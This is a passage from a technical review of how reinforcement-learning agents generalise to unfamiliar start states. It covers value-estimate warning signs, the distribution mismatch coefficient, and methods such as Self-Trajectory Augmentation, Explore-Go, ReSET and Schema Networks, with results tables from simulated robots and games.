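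Discounting also means that falls far in the future have little effect on Q-values. The Hopper agents that fell earned an average of 1,032, compared with 1,872 for those that stayed up. If reward accumulates at a steady rate, this corresponds to a fall after about 276 steps. Such a fall reduces the 500-step return by 45%, but the discounted value by only 0.99^276, or about 6%. Even an accurate Q-value would therefore drop only slightly, which may explain why the gap on Hopper is only 5%.

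### How the two findings fit together

DQN's value estimates in Amidar were too high, while SAC's Q-values were lower where the robot was going to fall. These findings are compatible because Witty and colleagues compared each estimate with the actual return, whereas Lan and colleagues compared estimates from different states with each other. Suppose an agent correctly estimates a value of 100 in a familiar state. In an unfamiliar one, it estimates 60 and gets a return of 10. Its estimate is lower in the unfamiliar state, as in Lan and colleagues' results, but still 50 too high, as in Witty and colleagues'.

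However, the SAC agents on Humanoid probably did not overestimate. Where they stayed up, an accurate Q-value would have been about 547, but theirs averaged 305. Where they fell, they earned a total reward of 319 on average, about what they normally earned in 58 steps. The discounted value of that reward is at most about 240, and less if the falls came at widely different times, but their Q-values averaged only 103.

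One possible reason for the difference is that SAC usually trains two value networks and uses the lower of their estimates, which pushes values down. DQN tends to overestimate, and the double Q-learning in Witty and colleagues' agent only reduces this. A video game and a running robot differ in so many other ways that we cannot tell from these two studies whether this explanation is correct.

### Distance from the training data

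Another possible warning sign, separate from the value estimate, is how unfamiliar the state is to the network. Witty and colleagues recorded their DQN's last-layer activations on training states and on the edited Amidar boards, and measured the distances between them. The agent did worst on the boards furthest from its training data, those with filled segments or a moved player.

A tester can calculate this distance, but not value estimate error, before the agent acts. The calculation requires access to the inside of the network and a sample of training states. The evidence is also thin, since it comes from five kinds of edit in one game.

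Distance can only reveal differences that the network represents. Witty and colleagues mention that a network might instead fail by treating two different situations as the same. If a Pong network has learned to represent the opponent's paddle and little about the ball, its representation of a state with a motionless opponent could match those from training, and the distance would be small even though the agent was about to miss.

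An agent that has learned the wrong goal might not trigger either warning. In CoinRun, reaching the end of a level always led to the reward during training, so the agent's value estimate would probably rise as it approached the end, wherever the coin was. A tester could check this by moving the coin and recording the estimates during each run. If they rose as usual, they would be highest just before the agent finished the level without the coin.

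## Does training on more varied starts and dynamics help?

If an agent fails because it trained in too few states, starting its training episodes in more states should help. Experiments mostly support this, although varied starts can slow learning, and some starting states help far more than others. Training with varied physics should help for the same reason, and it usually made simulated robots more robust when they were tested with altered dynamics.

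### The mismatch coefficient

Learning algorithms tend to fail to correct mistakes in states that rarely come up in training. Suppose an agent spends 0.1% of its training time in one region of a game, where a better choice of action would gain it 1 point per step. Correcting the mistake would raise its average by only 0.001 points per step, which could easily be hidden by random variation. If the best policy spends 10% of its time in that region, the same mistake would lower that policy's average by 0.1 points per step, 100 times as much.

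Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a bound. They let training episodes begin from a distribution μ that can differ from D, the distribution of starts on which the agent will be judged. D could be the usual starts or, for example, a set of human starts. The bound uses three other quantities:

- d*(s) is the share of time that the best policy π* spends in state s when it starts from D. Each later step counts for less, by the discount factor γ.
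- d(s) is the same share for the agent's own policy π when it starts from μ.
- ε is an upper limit on what the agent could gain, on average over d, by taking the best action once and then going back to its own policy.

If J is the expected discounted return from D, then

J(π*) − J(π) ≤ ε/(1 − γ) · max d*(s)/d(s) ≤ ε/(1 − γ)² · max d*(s)/μ(s),

where each maximum is over all states s.

The proof starts from the gap in return, which equals 1/(1 − γ) times the average gain, over states drawn from d*, from replacing the agent's action with the best policy's. In each state, this gain is at most the gain from the agent's best single change of action. Because that upper bound is never negative, averaging it over d* instead of d multiplies the result by at most the largest ratio of d*(s) to d(s), which gives the first inequality. The second follows because the first step of each episode makes up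 a share 1 − γ of the discounted time, so d(s) is at least (1 − γ)μ(s).

Researchers now call the largest value of d*(s)/μ(s) the distribution mismatch coefficient. If the best policy spends 10% of its time in a region where only 0.1% of training episodes begin, the coefficient is at least 10/0.1 = 100. Starting 1% of episodes there would reduce that region's ratio to 10. If every training episode begins in the same state and the best policy visits any other state, the coefficient is infinite. The first inequality may still give a finite bound in that case if the agent reaches those other states on its own.

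More variety is not always better. Suppose a game has 1,000 states and the best policy spends half its time in one of them. If training starts are spread evenly, the ratio of the best policy's visits to training starts for that state is 0.5/0.001 = 500. The coefficient reaches its minimum of 1 when the training starts match how often the best policy visits each state. A designer rarely knows those frequencies, and *Reinforcement Learning Reductions Analysis*, an overview of such proofs, describes the 2002 result as depending on "an oracle to the optimal state distribution". A practical substitute is to start training from states that competent agents or people have reached.

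This is still a weaker requirement than concentrability, a condition in many other proofs that requires the training data to cover the states that any policy might visit. According to *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (2020), it is significantly milder to assume a bounded ratio between how often the best policy visits a state and how often training starts there.

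The bound is too loose to predict scores and is more useful as a guide to where training should begin. With γ = 0.99 and a coefficient of 100, it allows a loss of a million times ε. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is 100, so the bound is informative only when ε is below 0.0001.

The coefficient also applies to changes in dynamics that the agent can observe, since these are equivalent to changes in the start state. If a robot carries a heavy load in 10% of its working episodes but in only 0.1% of its training episodes, the coefficient is again at least 100. For a load it never carried in training, the coefficient is infinite, and any success depends on how well the network generalises.

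### Wider starts in simulated robots

In *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018) varied both the number of training starts and the range of the test starts. In one task, Thrower, a simulated arm throws a ball into a box. Each random seed fixes the arm's initial state and the position of the box. They trained PPO agents on 1 to 100 seeds and tested them on 100 others. They then multiplied the initial state by up to 100 to produce more extreme test starts.

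The table shows average returns, which are negative in this task, so scores closer to zero are better.

| Training seeds | Normal starts | Multiplied by 20 | Multiplied by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −101.1 | −101.1 | −110.3 |
| 2 | −74.6 | −78.4 | −84.8 |
| 5 | −52.8 | −53.9 | −64.5 |
| 10 | −53.7 | −56.7 | −70.7 |
| 100 | −49.7 | −50.3 | −58.9 |

Five seeds were enough for most of the improvement. Zhang and colleagues conclude that generalisation improves significantly with more training seeds, which is true in every column. But more seeds did not reduce the number of points lost to extreme starts. Agents trained on one seed and those trained on 100 both lost about 9 points when the multiplier rose from 1 to 100, and those trained on 10 lost 17. The extra seeds probably helped mainly because the agent saw more positions of the box.

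The number of starts an agent needs also depends on the task. When Zhang and colleagues put five boxes in Thrower and told the agent which one to hit, even agents with 100 training seeds did noticeably worse on new seeds. With a single training seed, test scores rose at first and then fell as training continued, the usual pattern of overfitting. Also training the network to predict the next state and reward widened the gap between training and test scores when there were few seeds.

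In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) changed only the robot's starting posture. Their simulator normally draws each joint angle from the narrow range −0.1 to 0.1. They replaced this range with a fraction κ of the joint's full range, so κ = 1 allows any posture the joints permit. They trained TD3 agents on four walking robots, with ten seeds for each condition. They then compared agents trained on narrow starts with agents trained on the same broad starts used in the test.

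| Robot and width of test starts | Narrow training, narrow test | Narrow training, broad test | Broad training, broad test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, κ = 1 | 3,422 | 1,647 | 3,139 |
| HalfCheetah, κ = 1 | 2,808 | 2,118 | 2,002 |
| Hopper, κ = 0.3 | 2,300 | 761 | 1,358 |
| Walker2D, κ = 0.3 | 2,459 | 644 | 2,359 |
| Walker2D, κ = 0.5 | 2,459 | 199 | 1,793 |
| Walker2D, κ = 1 | 2,459 | 10 | 585 |

The agents with broad training serve as specialists, so the comparison controls for difficulty. On Walker2D with κ = 0.3, the agent with narrow training lost 1,815 points, but the specialist scored only 100 points below the usual return. At least 1,715 of the lost points were therefore due to a failure to generalise. With κ = 1, the specialist also did badly, perhaps because some of those postures are impossible to recover from or because TD3 had trouble learning from them.

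Broad training did not help in HalfCheetah, where the narrowly trained agent scored slightly higher even from broad starts. Reda and colleagues suggest that HalfCheetah and Ant settle into similar positions after falling, whatever their starting posture. This explanation fits HalfCheetah's result better than Ant's, since the narrowly trained Ant agent scored only slightly more than half of the specialist's return.

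In most of these environments, agents trained from a broad range of starts learned more slowly and finished with lower returns. Reda and colleagues explain that when early experience comes from very different postures, the agent gets little repeated practice in any one part of the state space. Each agent's learning curve measures performance on its own starts, and the broad starts are harder, so the lower final returns don't show that broad training makes a robot worse at ordinary walking.

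### Borrowing starts from other agents

Random postures include many that a walking robot would never need to handle. Lan and colleagues chose more relevant starts by taking them from agents that could already run. They first trained one or more SAC agents and saved the states from the best 75% of their episodes. A new agent then began about 90% of its training episodes from one of these states and played for 100 steps. The rest were ordinary episodes of up to 1,000 steps.

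The new agent started from the saved states and learned from the results of its own actions there. It did not train on the other agents' recorded steps, because most algorithms learn poorly from actions that their own policy would not choose.

The table gives the percentage of relay tests in which the robot fell. Self-Trajectory Augmentation, in the last column, takes its start states from the agent's own history.

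| Robot and source of test states | Plain SAC | Starts from 1 agent | Starts from 8 agents | Self-Trajectory Augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, SAC | 38.0 | 55.7 | 11.4 | 5.8 |
| Humanoid, PPO | 48.8 | 59.3 | 24.8 | 10.0 |
| Humanoid, SA-PPO | 83.8 | 90.8 | 59.9 | 25.2 |
| Walker2d, SAC | 26.9 | 28.6 | 8.1 | 7.3 |
| Hopper, SAC | 32.6 | 19.8 | 4.0 | 9.8 |

Borrowing start states from a single agent made Humanoid fall more often. Lan and colleagues suggest that the new agent overfitted to the other agent's way of running. With eight agents, the failure rate on SAC states dropped to less than a third of plain SAC's, but going from eight to 16 brought no clear improvement on Humanoid. The researchers think this is because Humanoid can run in more ways than even 16 agents can cover.

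The length of each practice run also mattered. With 16 source agents and SAC test states, Humanoid fell in 30.4% of tests after training with runs of 50 steps and in 13.2% after runs of 100. Runs of 200 or 500 steps gave slightly worse results than runs of 100. In earlier tests, most falls happened soon after the handover, so in long practice runs the agent would spend much of its time in states it could already handle.

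### Self-Trajectory Augmentation

Training 16 agents to improve a seventeenth is expensive. Self-Trajectory Augmentation (STA), which Lan and colleagues built on SAC, avoids this cost by saving states from the agent's own earlier episodes. An agent's way of moving changes as it learns, so its old states can be unfamiliar to its current policy. The method repeats these steps throughout training:

1. Begin about 10% of episodes from the usual start. Begin the others from a saved state and stop them after 100 steps.
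2. Add every step to the store of experience from which SAC learns.
3. Score each new state by the rewards collected over the next 50 steps. Save the state if its score is in the top 75% for the latest round of training.
4. When a saved start is needed, randomly draw five candidates whose scores are still good enough by the standard of the agent's best round so far.
5. Start from the candidate with the lowest Q-value, then continue training SAC as usual.

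The reward score removes states in which the robot was already falling. Since the score covers only the next 50 rewards, the method can also keep a good early state from an episode that later ended badly because of an exploratory move. The method then selects states where the Q-value predicts poor performance, even though the agent or an earlier version of it did well there. This selection relies on the finding that Q-values are better at detecting unfamiliar states than at predicting individual falls.

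On Humanoid, STA reduced failures on states from other SAC agents from 38.0% to 5.8%, and on states from SA-PPO agents, the hardest, from 83.8% to 25.2%. The spread in the SAC result also shrank, from 33.9 to 3.1 points, so good performance depended less on which agent was tested on which other agent's states. On Hopper, however, STA did worse than training on start states from eight other agents.

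Choosing the least familiar saved state accounts for much of the gain. With SAC test states, Humanoid fell in 19.7% of tests when the method picked one saved state at random, 8.5% when it chose the less familiar of two, and 5.8% when it chose the least familiar of five. Comparing more states helped less on Hopper, where Q-values barely differ between familiar and unfamiliar states.

STA did not make the robots worse at their usual task. With the same three million training steps, average returns from the usual start rose slightly on all three robots, for example from 5,650 to 5,899 on Humanoid. This answers a question that Reda and colleagues had left open, at least for starts close to states the agent has handled well.

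The published results may be somewhat optimistic, because Lan and colleagues tuned the standard for candidates separately for each robot. On Humanoid, failures on SAC states stayed between 4.4% and 9.1% across the four values they tried, but failures on SA-PPO states ranged from 25.2% to 48.5%. On Hopper, one value left failures on TD3 states at 28.5%, hardly better than plain SAC's 31.9%. Testing on a fresh set of agents would show how much the tuning mattered.

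STA agents still run in a single posture, and when they take over from a stranger agent, they bring the robot into that posture without falling. When plotted, their saved states cover a wider area than any one ordinary agent's states but still leave many gaps, so Lan and colleagues attribute the improvement to more general skill. As with the earlier t-SNE plot, the plot alone is not enough to establish this.

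### Explore-Go

STA returns to old states by restoring them in the simulator. Explore-Go, from Weltevrede and colleagues, instead has the agent reach new starting states by taking actions, as the random opening actions in Amidar did. At the beginning of each training episode, an exploration policy that ignores the task's rewards controls the agent for a number of steps drawn between 0 and a fixed maximum K. The main policy then takes over and treats the current state as the start of the episode, with any memory it has empty.

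In Four Rooms, the small maze, the exploration policy earned a bonus for trying actions it had rarely tried in a given state. The bonus was based on 1/√N(s, a), where N(s, a) is the number of times it had taken action a in state s, so an action tried four times earned half as much as one tried once. The exploration policy can be random, but a separate policy that learns from this bonus reaches a wider range of states.

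The main agent learns only from the steps after it takes over. This reduces the value errors that came with adding random moves to DQN's store of past steps, because the main policy continues from each new starting state and can correct its value estimate there.

This may also explain why STA worked when a larger store of old experience did not. Stored steps show what happened after an old policy acted, while a new run from an old state shows what the current policy can do there.

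Weltevrede and colleagues tested whether accurate values matter by comparing Explore-Go with methods that explored throughout each episode. In one of these methods, parallel copies of a DQN agent explored to different degrees and shared their experience. These agents tried a larger fraction of the possible state-action pairs than Explore-Go did, but had larger value errors and did worse in new mazes. Increasing plain DQN's exploration bonus gave a similar result. These results suggest that accurate values matter, but Weltevrede and colleagues acknowledge that the comparisons do not isolate the effect of accuracy, because the methods also visited different states.

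In the 2026 results, all test contexts were unreachable from the training contexts:

| Environment | What changed between contexts | Algorithms | Effect of Explore-Go in new contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Rooms | Start, goal and doorways | DQN and PPO | Better with both, although PPO did worse in training |
| ViZDoom's My Way Home, a maze seen in first person | Start and goal | A version of PPO with memory | Significantly better, with similar training performance |
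| Finger Turn and Reacher, two simulated robot tasks | Starting posture and target | SAC, with and without altered training images | Better |

In Four Rooms, agents trained on 200 contexts and were tested on 200 new ones, with 20 seeds per method. Performance there was not very sensitive to K. Exploration steps counted towards each agent's training, so Explore-Go's main policy learned from fewer steps, but Explore-Go still did better in new contexts. Weltevrede and colleagues also reported an improvement on Procgen in 2024, but the revised paper uses other benchmarks.

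The mismatch coefficient cannot explain these results, because they involve contexts that the agent cannot reach by exploring. The better explanation is that training on more states makes false clues less reliable, as in the cross-shaped grid.

Nearly all these tasks involve reaching a place or a target. Explore-Go may be less suitable for a robot like Humanoid, because its exploration policy ignores rewards and the robot would probably fall over before reaching a useful running posture. STA avoids that problem by saving states from successful runs.

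### Robots that follow written instructions

Vision-language-action (VLA) models control robots from camera images and written instructions. Most learn by imitating human demonstrations rather than by trial and error, so their failures are not direct evidence about reinforcement learning. They also struggle with unfamiliar starts, however. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) changed seven features of a standard set of simulated tasks, including the camera angle, the lighting and the robot's initial state. Success rates could fall from about 95% to below 30% after modest changes, and the models were especially sensitive to changes in the robot's initial state.

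Reinforcement learning may help a model cope with new starts. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (Liu et al., 2025) compares further training of a VLA model by imitation and by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning with PPO made the model more robust than imitation did in tests of how it carried out a task, which included new starting poses for the robot. The two methods did about equally well when only the visual appearance changed. One likely reason for PPO's advantage is that a model that practises for itself also meets the consequences of its own mistakes, few of which appear in successful demonstrations, so it trains on more varied states even when its starts are not deliberately varied.

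Dai, Keyser and Losey (2025), in *Prepare Before You Act*, took the opposite approach by making unfamiliar starts more like familiar ones. If a box hides the cup a robot has to pick up, their method, ReSET, has the robot move the box first. One network estimates from the camera image whether the scene is simple enough for the robot's usual policy. If it is not, another network predicts how a person would move the objects, and a separate policy turns this prediction into movements. The robot checks the scene again after each rearrangement and begins the task once the scene is simple enough.

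The first network learns from videos of people rearranging objects. Dai and colleagues assume that the scene gets simpler as a video goes on, so they label later frames as easier. They report that, with the same total amount of training data, ReSET handled unfamiliar starts better than several imitation-trained systems, including VLA models.

They also derive an upper limit on the gap between training and test error for a simplified linear model. The limit is proportional to √(V/n), where V is the total variance of the starting states and n is the number of training examples. Halving the spread of the states divides V by four and so halves the limit, as would collecting four times as many examples. Real robot policies are not linear, and a smaller upper limit does not guarantee a smaller gap.

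Making the starts more alike can also remove information the robot needs. Dai and colleagues point out that always putting the cup in the same place behind the box would reduce variation, but the robot still couldn't see the cup. Moving the box reduces variation and makes the task possible.

### Changing the representation

A designer can change how the agent represents states instead of giving it more states to learn from. Kansky and colleagues' Schema Networks represent a game as a set of objects with properties such as position. The program learns local rules of cause and effect, for example that a ball bounces when it meets a paddle. It chooses actions by working backwards from a reward to the events that would cause it.

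A rule about balls and paddles still applies if the paddle starts somewhere new or a wall appears in the middle of the screen. Without retraining, Schema Networks transferred better to altered versions of Breakout than A3C (the parallel version of A2C), which learned from the game's images. They also learned the original game faster.

The comparison is not entirely fair, because Schema Networks received the objects already separated from the picture. But an object list alone is not enough to make an agent generalise. The tree-based Pong agents had one too, and they still learned to follow the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. The advantage of Schema Networks probably comes from learning rules for what causes each event and planning with them. This is harder when the relevant objects are hard to identify.

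### What each method needs

| Method | What the designer needs | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Broad random starts | A simulator that can set the starting state, and sensible limits for it | Some starts may be impossible to recover from |
| Random opening actions | No special access to the environment | The actions may end the episode or lead only to nearby states |
| Starts from other agents | Resets to exact saved states, and several good agents | With 16 source agents, training costs 17 times as much |
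| Self-Trajectory Augmentation | Resets to exact saved states, and rewards frequent enough to score them | It relies on Q-values to identify unfamiliar states |
| Explore-Go | A policy that can explore without ending the episode | Exploration uses up training steps |
| Varied physics | A simulator with adjustable physics, and a realistic range of values | Too wide a range can reduce performance |
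| ReSET | Videos of people rearranging objects, and recordings of the robot handling objects | The robot must be able to simplify the scene |
| Schema Networks | Objects and their properties, separated from the image | Relevant objects may be hard to define or detect |

Restoring an exact state is easy in most simulators but rarely possible with a physical robot, because nobody can put it back in mid-stride with every joint moving at its earlier speed. A designer could use STA in simulation and then transfer the policy to the robot, but the policy would also have to cope with any differences between simulated and real physics. Explore-Go and random opening actions don't require such resets, although a real robot could damage itself while exploring.
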